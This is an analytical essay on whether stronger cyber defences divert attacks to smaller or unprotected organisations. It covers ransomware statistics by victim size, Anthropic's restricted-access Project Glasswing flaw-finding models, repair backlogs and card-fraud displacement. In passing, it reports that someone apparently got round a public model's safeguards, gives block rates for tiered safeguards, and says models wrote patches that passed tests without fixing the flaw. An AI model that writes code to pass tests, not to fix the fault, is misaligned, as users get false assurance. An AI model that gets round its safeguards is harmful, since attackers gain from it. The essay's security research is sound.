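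Physical distance does not predict well where displaced internet attacks will go. A hacker who fails to get into a hospital in Boston can try one in Brisbane a minute later. The closest substitute is a target that runs the same software or holds the same kind of data, so researchers looking for diverted attacks would have to search among those targets, much as Gonzalez-Navarro looked for thefts of the same car models in other states.

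## Are cyberattacks moving to smaller organisations?

Most figures on cyberattacks by size of victim concern ransomware, in which criminals break into a network, encrypt the victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Many gangs also steal data and threaten to publish it. They name victims on websites called leak sites, so anyone can count the victims listed. Several security companies reported in 2025 and 2026 that gangs were turning from large organisations to smaller ones. Diversion could explain such a shift, but so could several other things.

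### What displacement would look like

If better defences at large firms were diverting attacks to small ones, attacks on large firms should fall, or at least grow more slowly than elsewhere, at about the time their defences improve. Attacks on small firms should also rise by more than the general trend.

Suppose gangs attack 100 large firms and 300 small ones in a year. Attacking then gets easier, and with unchanged defences both numbers would rise by half, to 150 and 450. But the large firms improve their defences and avert 50 attacks, 25 of which move to small firms. That leaves 100 attacks on large firms and 475 on small ones, so some attacks have moved even though the number on large firms hasn't fallen. Of the 175 extra attacks on small firms, 25 moved from large firms and 150 would have happened anyway.

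The small firms' share of all attacks is an even weaker measure of displacement. It rises from 75% to 82.6%. If none of the averted attacks had moved to small firms, it would have risen to 81.8%, and if all of them had, to 83.3%. The share rises mainly because large firms suffer fewer attacks, whether or not those attacks move. To measure displacement, researchers need to estimate how many attacks small firms would have faced without it. Gonzalez-Navarro could do this for Mexican cars because theft had been steady before the trackers arrived, but ransomware has not been steady.

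### Reports of a shift

The most widely quoted figures come from Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency payments. *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026) reports that the company counted nearly 8,000 leak-site postings in 2025, 50% more than in 2024, while ransom payments fell by 8% to $820 million. Poddar's explanation is that large organisations increasingly refuse to pay, so gangs pursue smaller ones in greater numbers. Poddar supports this with a comment by Corsin Camichel, founder of the research site eCrime.ch, who saw fewer big breaches and more small ones. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* covers the same analysis but gives nearly the opposite account, reporting that the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565 as more gangs focused on larger victims.

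Even the fall in payments is doubtful, because Chainalysis keeps finding more past payments as it links more accounts to gangs. The Record notes that Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million, later raised it to $892 million, and expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024.

Leak-site counts can also misstate the number of attacks. Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues (2026), in *Ransomware Under Pressure*, warn that gangs usually post only victims who refuse to negotiate or pay, so postings can rise because fewer victims pay. This effect was probably small in 2025. The telecoms and security company Verizon, which compiles breach cases from almost a hundred contributors, found that the share of victims who didn't pay rose from 64% to 69% between its last two annual reports. With the same number of attacks,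 that would increase postings by about 8%, far less than 50%. Some gangs also invent victims or repost old ones.

Sadayappan and the other researchers work at Google, which sells threat intelligence and help responding to break-ins. Among posted victims whose number of employees they could estimate, they found a shift from larger organisations to smaller ones. They think stronger security at large organisations is a plausible cause. They also cite leaked chats from 2024 in which a member of the Basta gang suggested that attacking smaller companies' networks would work better. This is the most direct evidence that criminals consider such a move, though it is one remark from one gang.

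The bias in leak sites could hide part of the shift. If large firms refuse to pay more often than they used to, their share of postings should grow, but Sadayappan and colleagues found that it fell. On the other hand, the busiest leak site around the start of 2025 belonged to a new group, FunkSec, and many of its attacks seem to have been minor website break-ins. A new group like this can add many small victims even if no established gang has stopped attacking large ones.

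Verizon's figures by firm size also suggest a shift towards small organisations, which it defines as those with fewer than 1,000 employees. In its *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Small- and Medium-Sized Business Snapshot* (2025), ransomware featured in 88% of 2,842 breaches at small organisations and 39% of 751 at large ones. That is roughly 2,500 and 290 cases, so small organisations were about 90% of the ransomware victims. In the *2026 DBIR* (2026), they were about 96% of victims of known size.

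On these numbers, large organisations' share fell by more than half in a year. But the number of small-firm incidents in the data jumped from 3,049 to 7,256, while total incidents grew by less than half. A jump that large may partly reflect which contributors sent in cases and how often they recorded the victim's size. Verizon warned in 2025 that its mix of contributors might affect the comparison.

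A large firm can still be more likely to be attacked than a small one, even though small firms make up 96% of victims, because most firms are small. If one firm in 200 has more than 1,000 staff, and such firms are 4% of victims, each is about eight times as likely to be a victim as a small firm is.

Verizon describes many of the attacks on small organisations as opportunistic. Gangs attack whichever organisations have a stolen password in circulation or an unpatched flaw in a device connected to the internet. If large firms close their gaps, a larger share of the openings a gang finds will be at small firms, even if the gang never decided to target them. As in the earlier example of the gang that scanned 1,000 firms, this raises the small firms' risk only if the gang finds more openings than its members can exploit.

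Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) predicts that shrinking profits will push gangs towards the largest organisations, the only ones that can pay enough to cover the rising cost of getting in. A member of the Medusa gang, for example, offered a BBC employee 15% of any ransom in return for access through a work computer. Coveware helps victims respond to extortion and belongs to the backup company Veeam. According to the report, groups such as Akira attack as many mid-sized companies as they can for modest ransoms, while others spend more on breaking into a few large ones. The median victim in the third quarter of 2025 had 362 employees, 27% more than in the previous quarter.

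Google's researchers and Coveware start from much the same facts (falling profits and better-defended large firms) but expect gangs to move in opposite directions. Both could be right about different gangs, in which case the average size of victims might hardly change even if many attackers changed targets.

### Three in four victims

The longest consistent series comes from Black Kite, which sells tools for assessing the cyber risk of companies and their suppliers. *Who Gets Hit* covers 13,336 ransomware incidents in North America and Europe from January 2023 to June 2026, and includes only victims whose revenue Black Kite could verify. Mid-sized firms (annual revenue between $10 million and $1 billion) were 74.6% of victims in 2023, 72.1% in 2024, 74.0% in 2025 and 72.3% in the first half of 2026. The number of mid-sized victims rose by 44% between 2023 and 2025.

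This steady share is evidence against a large shift of attacks from the biggest companies to mid-sized ones, which would have raised it. Attacks could still have shifted from the biggest firms to the smallest without changing the share, because the remaining quarter of victims includes both firms with revenue above $1 billion and firms with revenue below $10 million. If the biggest firms had gone from 15% of victims to 5%, and the smallest from 12% to 22%, the share in the middle would have stayed at 73%. The data may also miss many of the smallest firms, because their revenue is probably the hardest to verify.

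The middle group is very broad as well, since a firm at the top of it has 100 times the revenue of one at the bottom. Black Kite's breakdown reveals a good deal of change inside it:

| Victim's yearly revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million to $50 million | 1,171 | 1,391 | 1,821 | +56% |
| $50 million to $500 million | 1,023 | 970 | 1,474 | +44% |
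| $500 million to $1 billion | 126 | 70 | 45 | −64% |
| All mid-sized firms | 2,320 | 2,431 | 3,340 | +44% |

This looks like displacement, but the shortfall at the top and the excess at the bottom would nearly match whatever the cause. Attacks on all three groups together grew by 44%. At that rate, the top group would have had 181 attacks in 2025, 136 more than it did, and the bottom group would have had 135 fewer than it did. The middle group grew at almost exactly that rate, so any shortfall at the top has to appear as an excess at the bottom.

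The figures are more useful for estimating the most that could have moved. Attacks on the smallest of these firms rose by 650 a year. Even if all 136 missing attacks went to them, that would explain only about a fifth of the rise. Attacks diverted from companies above $1 billion could add to this, but Black Kite does not report those companies separately.

The timing only partly fits diversion. In 2024, attacks fell in the two larger groups and rose by 19% in the smallest, as diversion would predict. But police also disrupted two leading gangs, LockBit and Clop, that year. According to Coveware, Clop's campaigns against widely used file-transfer software periodically catch large enterprises, and Verizon notes that ransomware gangs heavily exploited flaws in such software in 2023. The number of large victims may therefore have been unusually high in 2023 and fallen in 2024 for reasons unrelated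 to their defences.

The pattern then partly reversed. In 2025 attacks rose by 52% on firms with revenue between $50 million and $500 million, but by only 31% on smaller firms. Attacks on the largest firms kept falling that year, then rose from 21 in the first half of 2025 to 29 in the first half of 2026. If steadily improving defences were pushing attackers towards smaller firms, those firms' share of attacks should have kept growing.

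Changes this large also happen for reasons unrelated to firm size. Between the same two half-years, the number of mid-sized victims rose from 370 to 545 in Europe and fell from 1,283 to 1,145 in North America. One could just as easily read those figures as displacement from North America to Europe, but they don't show whether the same gangs were behind both changes.

*Mid-Market Is the Routine Target* announces that Black Kite is building products for these firms, so the company has an interest in drawing attention to them. Its counts are still useful, and the steady share they show is a less dramatic finding than criminals shifting from big companies to small ones. But neither Black Kite nor the other companies surveyed a random sample of firms every year, including those that were never attacked. An official survey of that kind would be a much better guide to whether small firms' risk is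 rising.

### Attacked more, or hurt more?

Small firms could suffer more damage even if attackers treated everyone the same. Sophos, which sells firewalls and security monitoring, commissioned *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Among victims with 100 to 250 employees, 34% stopped the attack before the criminals could encrypt data or extort money, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000 employees.

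With 218 firms in the smaller group and 401 in the larger, the 12-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For firms of intermediate size, however, the figure stays between 40% and 43% rather than rising steadily with size. A separate web summary, Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), describes the smallest firms as "falling further behind", but the full report compares firms by size for only one year, so it can't show whether the gap is growing.

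The Sophos survey covered only organisations that had already been attacked, so it doesn't measure which organisations attackers choose. But its figures show how a difference in defences could be mistaken for displacement. At the rates Sophos found, 100 attacks on small firms would lead to 66 cases of encryption or extortion, and 100 attacks on large firms to 54. If large firms had once been no better than small ones at stopping attacks, their improvement would have cut successful attacks on them by 18% and raised small firms' share of all successful attacks from 50% to 55%, even with no change in whom criminals targeted. Leak sites and breach reports mostly record successful attacks, so we can't use them to distinguish this effect from a real change in targets.

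Small organisations have fewer people to stop an attack. In the World Economic Forum survey, 46% of small organisations reported a lack of cybersecurity skills, against 29% of large ones. The shortage was worse in the public sector, at 57%. Larger companies also made more use of AI security tools. Among employers with more than 100,000 staff, 49% said geopolitical tension had led them to work more closely with government agencies or groups that share information about threats, compared with 26% of those with 1,000 staff or fewer.

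Sophos found a much smaller difference. Among the smallest firms it surveyed, 43% blamed the attack partly on having too few people, compared with 40% of the largest and lower figures in between. One reason may be that Sophos asked only victims. If well-staffed large firms avoid ransomware, the large firms that are hit will tend to be short of staff. The World Economic Forum's figures are a better guide to the gap in resources because its survey wasn't limited to organisations that had been attacked. Neither survey covers the smallest organisations well, and Sophos left out those with fewer than 100 staff.

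### New attacks rather than moved ones

AI could increase attacks on small organisations without diverting any from large ones. A small firm may not pay enough to justify the cost of an attack. In the Sophos survey, victims with revenue below $50 million that paid a ransom paid a median of $50,000, while those above $5 billion paid $5.7 million. If one attempt in 20 on a small firm ended in a $50,000 payment, each attempt would bring in $2,500 on average. A gang would leave small firms alone if each attempt cost $4,000 in staff time and tools, but would start attacking them if AI cut the cost to $1,000. It wouldn't have to give up any large targets, provided that AI carried out most of each attack.

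The displacement rate *r* in the outsider formula would be zero for these attacks, so removing protection from large firms wouldn't help small ones, which would need their own defences either way.

Some costs have clearly fallen. Criminals called access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others. Poddar reports that access to a victim cost $1,427 on average in early 2023 and $439 three years later. The Record attributes the drop to a glut of cheap access of limited use, which AI and password-stealing malware helped produce. The saving of about $1,000 matters little to a gang hoping for $5.7 million, but it would be 40% of what an attempt on the small firm in the example is worth.

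Attackers also use AI. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which covers cases up to November 2025, the median attacker in its data on AI use had sought AI help with 15 documented techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware Verizon observed involved rare techniques. Criminals were mostly using AI to do familiar things with less effort, which could make small targets worthwhile. Newer tools need even less labour. Arete (2026), a firm that responds to cyberattacks, describes an FBI alert about ARTEX, a program that turns plain-language instructions into a series of automated attack steps. Its developer has taken down the original copy, but attackers still have access to the program.

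It is harder to say how much AI contributed to the rise in attacks in 2025, because even without it, criminals could already reach many victims at once, with little effort per victim, through a flaw in common software. Black Kite's *What 6000 Ransomware Attacks Tell Us* (2025) links about 400 victims to a single flaw in software made by Cleo, and Coveware traces Akira's record number of attacks in July and August 2025 to another such flaw.

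New attacks should follow a different pattern from diverted ones. If AI is making small targets worthwhile for the first time, victims should include organisations smaller than those gangs used to attack, and typical ransoms should fall. The evidence on ransoms is mixed so far, since the median payment rose in Chainalysis's data but fell from $1 million to $769,000 in the Sophos survey. If protection is diverting attacks, the extra victims should be close substitutes for the protected firms as targets, and the attacks on them should begin soon after the protection arrives.

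Researchers could test for diversion by tracking individual flaws. If attacks are being diverted, then when some firms repair a flaw early, attacks using it should increase on the firms that still have it. To allow for the general growth in attacks, researchers could compare this increase with the change in attacks through flaws that nobody repaired early. They can't use the figures for 2023 to 2025 to test the effect of AI flaw-finding programmes, which came later, but they could test it if the programmes' members recorded which flaws they repaired and when.

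## Restricted access to AI that finds software flaws

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026, is the clearest case so far of a developer giving a powerful security tool only to organisations it chooses. The tool, Claude Mythos Preview, was a model that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it had no safeguards that could reliably stop criminals from using the model to find and exploit flaws.

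The launch partners were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Amazon Web Services, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

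### From fifty partners to three tiers

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

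Later that month Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Almost immediately, on 12 June, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch the models off for every customer to comply. By Anthropic's account, the government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the demonstration the company saw had uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in US export controls on AI. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's partners could presumably keep using that older model until the others returned in July.

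In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on less capable models. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, describes the three tiers of the new programme:

| Tier | Who can apply | What members can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Access | Critical infrastructure operators of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Respond to attacks, study malicious software, find and confirm flaws |
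| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also carry out authorised test break-ins |
| Specialized Access | Verified organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank payments | Work with the fewest blocks |

Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews new applicants together with the US government. All three tiers include the same models but have very different safeguards. In a test of multi-stage attacks, the public model blocked every attempt at the first request. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts, and Red Team Access blocked none.

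Anthropic kept the division between public and vetted users when it released its next models on 9 November. Its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards on public models also hinder defenders, because they block most cybersecurity work, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

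OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives approved users a version of its models with different safeguards. In June it also announced Project Daybreak, whose partners aim to "Patch the Planet", according to *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet.

### What a member's repairs do for outsiders

Only members have access to Mythos, but when a repair to shared software is published, anyone can install it. When a member repairs code that no one else runs, outsiders get no benefit, and attackers may target them instead.

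Both effects can happen at once. In the example of the two ticket sellers, an attempted break-in at either firm succeeded one time in five, and the criminal chose between them at random, so each firm had a 10% chance of a break-in. Suppose that 60% of the risk comes from flaws in a component that both firms use, and the rest from each firm's own code. The firm with the model repairs every flaw in its own systems, and the component's maker publishes a fix. If the other firm installs the fix, an attempt there succeeds only 8% of the time. The criminal now always picks that firm, but its chance of a break-in still falls from 10% to 8%. If only 40% of the risk had come from the shared component, its chance would have risen to 12%.

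In the earlier example of 100 firms, with 30 members and a displacement rate of 0.18, diversion multiplies an outsider's risk by about 1.08. Shared repairs would have to remove only about 7% of the increased risk to bring it back to its original level. With 90 members, diversion multiplies the risk by 2.62, and shared repairs would have to remove 62%.

Who benefits from a repair depends less on who owns the code than on who runs it. Microsoft owns its code, but outsiders run it on their own computers and benefit when the company repairs it. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), notes that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Everyone who updated the browser got those repairs. The same report describes a partner bank that used the model to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. That helped the bank and its customer, but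 the fraudster could try the same trick on a bank without the model.

Someone who cared only about outsiders might have chosen many of the same very large companies as the first partners, even though the choice looks like favouritism. A repair by Microsoft or Apple protects far more outsiders than a repair to a small firm's booking system. The case is weaker for a bank, which mostly runs its own code.

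The programme is also small compared with the number of possible targets. Suppose attackers considered a million organisations equally attractive and 200 of them were members. Even if members became impossible to attack and every attack moved to outsiders, the risk to each outsider would rise by only 0.02%. Members are more attractive targets than the average outsider, though. If each had attracted 1,000 times as many attacks, moving them all would raise outsiders' risk by a fifth. Attackers would probably spread those attacks unevenly, so a large bank that Anthropic did not admit would face a greater increase in risk than a furniture shop.

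### Those who update late

Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw, by comparing the old version of the program with the new one, and then attack anyone who still has the old version. In the ticket example, if the second firm does not install the fix, an attempt there still succeeds 20% of the time and the criminal always chooses that firm, so the firm's risk doubles. If the published fix makes the attack easier, the risk rises further.

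Researchers usually keep the details of a flaw private until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if one arrives sooner. In open-source software, however, the changed code is often visible as soon as the maintainers release it. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview make these delays more dangerous, because the models reduce the time and money needed to turn a known flaw into an attack.

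One flaw Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to encrypt their connections. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a particular bank. The maintainers have fixed the library, but The Next Web points out that it is built into cars, industrial control systems and connected household devices. Many owners of such devices can't update the library themselves and have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a new version.

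So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and attackers were known to have exploited only two. Todd cites an earlier VulnCheck report that found attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found by AI, about the usual rate for all flaws.

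VulnCheck, a company that sells information about flaws and exploits, takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that the repairs arrived in time, or that the flaws were hard to reach in practice. I think it weakens the fear that publishing thousands of AI-found flaws would quickly lead to a wave of attacks on people who update late. But most of the findings are still secret, and nobody detects every attack.

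### The repair backlog

By late May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that the partners found 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had repaired.

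Much better information is available on the open-source software that Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of its results, and Openwall (2026), a site for security software and mailing lists, preserved some of the May figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
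| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic's reports grew by about 150 a week, while known repairs grew by about 23. At that rate of repair, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new reports arrived. This estimate is probably too high, because some reports are mistaken and some repairs go unnoticed, but the backlog was clearly growing.

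VulnCheck counted fewer repairs, finding only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list that tracks each finding separately. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had reached maintainers without being marked fixed. The ledger and the dashboard therefore show nearly the same number of flaws reported by Anthropic, but different numbers repaired by maintainers. The repair counts may differ because the ledger hides most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, so some completed repairs may not yet appear there.

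VulnCheck divides the 217 repairs by all 37,966 findings to get a repair rate of 0.6%. This is unfair to the programme because it includes findings that nobody has reported to maintainers, who therefore can't repair them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls these findings candidates and defines them as any crashes or suspected flaws that Claude produced, before anyone checked them. Of the reported flaws, 4% have been repaired according to the ledger and 12% according to the dashboard. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German review of the dispute, adds that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without those repairs appearing in either source.

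Even 12% is low, and repairs to private code have gone much faster. Anthropic reported in May that customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The company attributes much of the difference to the fact that these customers were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. So the repairs that would help outsiders most are also the slowest to arrive. Meanwhile, a firm with access can repair its private code and become a less attractive target, diverting attacks to outsiders before the open-source repairs reach them.

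### Maintainers' time is the crowded resource

More computing power lets Anthropic look for more flaws, but someone who understands the software still has to check each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything. Maintainers' time therefore becomes crowded in Buchanan's sense. Unlike the members of his swimming club, the organisations that send the reports don't own the crowded resource. When their reports take up a maintainer's week, everyone who uses the software waits longer for fixes, including people with no access to the model. Anthropic acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

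The original funding was mainly for finding flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in direct donations to open-source groups. The credits could also help with writing fixes, but they don't pay maintainers for their time.

Anthropic faced a similar shortage. It hires outside security firms to check findings before they go to maintainers, and in October it had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that avoids this backlog. Projects that sign up get the model's reports as soon as a scan finishes, with no human check. As KIberblick's *OSS Scanner* (2026) argues, this solves Anthropic's problem but solves the maintainers' problem only if they have time to check the reports.

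The experience of curl, a program that transfers data between computers, suggests that the checking can take much of that time. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had published by early November, he had rejected 19 because they weren't security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and still had nine to assess.

Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week and needs one hour to check a report and four more to repair a real flaw. If nine reports in ten are real, the maintainer can handle about two reports a week and repair about two flaws. If only one in four is real, the maintainer can handle five reports but repairs an average of 1.25 flaws. Sending reports faster would then reduce the number of repairs. The opposite would be true for a maintainer with spare time, which is presumably why Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can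 already keep up with reports of serious flaws. The service also favours established projects and usually turns new ones away, so maintainers who are short of time benefit least from it, even though it is free.

Poor severity ratings make the queue of reports harder to manage, because a maintainer who can't tell which are urgent may fix less urgent flaws first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

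AI could relieve the shortage by writing the repairs too. Mierczuk and colleagues asked the versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 available to vetted security users to repair six serious, complicated flaws. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Few repairs met this standard. The models often blocked some exploits but not others, or wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the cause.

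Six difficult flaws don't fairly represent everyday repair work, and the leading models have improved since then. In April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux operating system, had already described some AI-written repairs as "pretty good". If newer models can write repairs that maintainers trust, the backlog could shrink quickly. Until then, I expect another $1 million spent on maintainers to protect more outsiders than another $1 million spent on scanning.

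### How long does the head start last?

Anthropic justifies restricted access as a head start for defenders of the most important systems. It expects other developers to catch up, and it wants defenders to repair flaws in those systems before attackers have tools to find them.

Similar proposals predate Glasswing. *Asymmetry by Design* recommended in 2025 that developers give defenders early access to AI with hacking skills, and Toner argued that society should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads to prepare for it. This aim is more modest than permanently keeping the capability from attackers, and it succeeds only if defenders do enough in that time.

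In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a criminal can strip out its safeguards. By that estimate, the best open-weight models of mid-October were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of March or April, when Glasswing's partners were starting work. The head start from Mythos Preview may therefore have nearly run out by the end of 2026.

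The head start could last longer. In June, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, though it was less sure of the gain in finding them. If ordinary closed models take seven months to catch up and open-weight models take another six or seven, the head start in exploiting flaws would last until about May 2027. Anthropic's own forecast of 6 to 12 months from June gives a range of December 2026 to June 2027.

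Members also keep getting newer models, so they will still have a lead over attackers when an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview, because by then they will have Mythos 5.2 or its successor. But they will no longer be the only ones able to find the flaws that Mythos Preview can find.

A seven-month head start is enough for a company with its own engineers to repair its software. Anthropic found in May that repairing a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average, although this average excludes flaws that nobody had repaired yet. Repairing shared software involves more steps. If checking a finding takes two months, the maintainer takes three months to reach it, and users take another three to install the update, they get the repair a month after the head start ends.

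Published figures suggest that such delays are common. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 repairs known by November were for those flaws, more than 60% of them had no known repair after five months. Some of those reports were probably mistaken or duplicates, but some of the repairs must have been for flaws reported later.

Other people are also finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that someone had repaired before Anthropic reported them. That number is small, but it covers only the few findings whose details were public. If honest researchers can find a flaw independently while it waits in Anthropic's queue, attackers may be able to find it too. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough and announced more help for open-source projects and operators of critical infrastructure.

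### Who was left out

The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, was a launch partner, and $2.5 million of the donations went through it. Its chief executive, Zemlin (2026), argued in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that advanced security tools had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, while the maintainers of software that everyone uses had to manage alone. He wanted access spread evenly and supported Glasswing because it would give maintainers the model for free. But events over the following months suggest that providing free access was the easier part of the problem.

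Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that the partners included no labour union, civil society group or organisation that holds AI companies to account. They accept that one could see Mythos as a security problem that needed security experts, but reply that large cyberattacks affect much more than security. Most such groups have no widely used code to scan, so admitting them would have produced few repairs. They could still have helped, for example by pressing the partners to publish how many flaws they had repaired and how quickly. Neither a company selling access to the model nor a partner with a poor repair record has much reason to insist on that.

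Anthropic has partly addressed the complaint about small organisations. In April, a regional hospital could use the model only if it was a chosen partner, but since October it has been able to apply for Defense Access. An ordinary shop still doesn't qualify, but it probably couldn't do much with the model anyway, because other companies write nearly all of its software. I am more concerned about the small companies that write specialised software for customers like dentists or local schools. Few of them would meet a standard based on harm to 100 million people, and their customers depend entirely on them for repairs. These companies can buy tools built on Anthropic's public models, which may be enough for simpler flaws.

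Poorer countries are in a similar position. The programme's partners come from "more than 15 countries", so most countries have none, although many of the partners' products are used there. Shared repairs can still reach countries outside the programme. Anthropic's list of published flaws includes a serious one in DHIS2, an open-source system that health ministries in dozens of lower-income countries use to manage their data. Those ministries could get the repair without joining the programme, but they need staff who can install it before someone uses the published details to attack them.

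Access could also depend on nationality. The June order would have excluded a Kenyan hospital's engineers even if they passed Anthropic's checks, and the US government now helps decide which applicants are admitted to the highest tier. A foreign organisation that builds its defences around one of these models risks losing access to it overnight.

### Has anyone measured displacement?

No published study appears to have measured whether attacks moved from Glasswing's members to outsiders. Mosk's comparison of US and Chinese firms shows that access increased the number of flaws firms disclosed, but it doesn't show what attackers did next. VulnCheck records whether attackers used particular flaws, but two exploited flaws are far too few for a statistical test.

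Researchers could measure the benefit to members by comparing attacks in April and May on organisations that joined in April with attacks on those that joined in June. The two groups probably resemble each other more closely than they resemble the average firm. To measure diversion, researchers would also need to follow similar targets that stayed outside, such as banks of similar size in the same country, and check whether attacks on them increased after the members made their repairs.

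It may also be too early for much diversion to have happened. While attackers lack a model as good as Mythos Preview, they can't find many of the flaws that members are repairing, so those repairs give them little reason to switch targets. Once open-weight models catch up, attackers will find fewer openings at members and many at organisations that never had the tool. That will give them a reason to switch, unless AI has made attacks so easy that they try everyone anyway. To study whether this happens, researchers will need to know when each member repaired its flaws, but more than half of the partners Anthropic surveyed did not disclose even how many they had repaired.

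## Fraud and impersonation: who is covered

Payment card fraud provides one of the best records of what criminals do when a protection spreads. Banks sort fraud losses by method, so researchers can see whether a fall in one kind of fraud coincides with a rise in another. Countries also replaced magnetic stripes with chips at different times, so some were protected before others.

### How a chip defeats a copied card

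A magnetic stripe gives the payment terminal the same verification code every time, so anyone who copies the stripe onto another card can make purchases with it. A chip uses a secret key to create a new code for each purchase from the card's details and something unique to that purchase, such as a serial number. The bank does the same calculation and checks that the codes match. As Sullivan explains in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards*, a thief who steals the code from one purchase can't use it for the next.

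Britain switched to chips between 2003 and 2006, and customers also had to enter a PIN, which made stolen cards harder to use. But the chip played no part when someone bought online or by telephone. The new cards also kept a magnetic stripe, for use in places without chip readers. Criminals took advantage of both gaps, as figures from Sullivan and from King (2012), in *Chip-and-PIN*, and King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, show:

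| Losses on British cards | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 | 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfeit cards | £97m | £170m | £48m | £24m |
| Online, telephone and mail orders | £183m | £328m | £226m | £409m |

Counterfeiting rose by 75% in the three years to 2008 because criminals copied the stripes of British cards and used them abroad. Inside Britain, counterfeiting losses fell from £46 million in 2006 to £17 million in 2010. Losses abroad also fell when other European countries installed chip readers. The United States still relied on stripes, and its share of the fraud committed abroad on British cards rose from 14% in 2005 to 23% in 2010.

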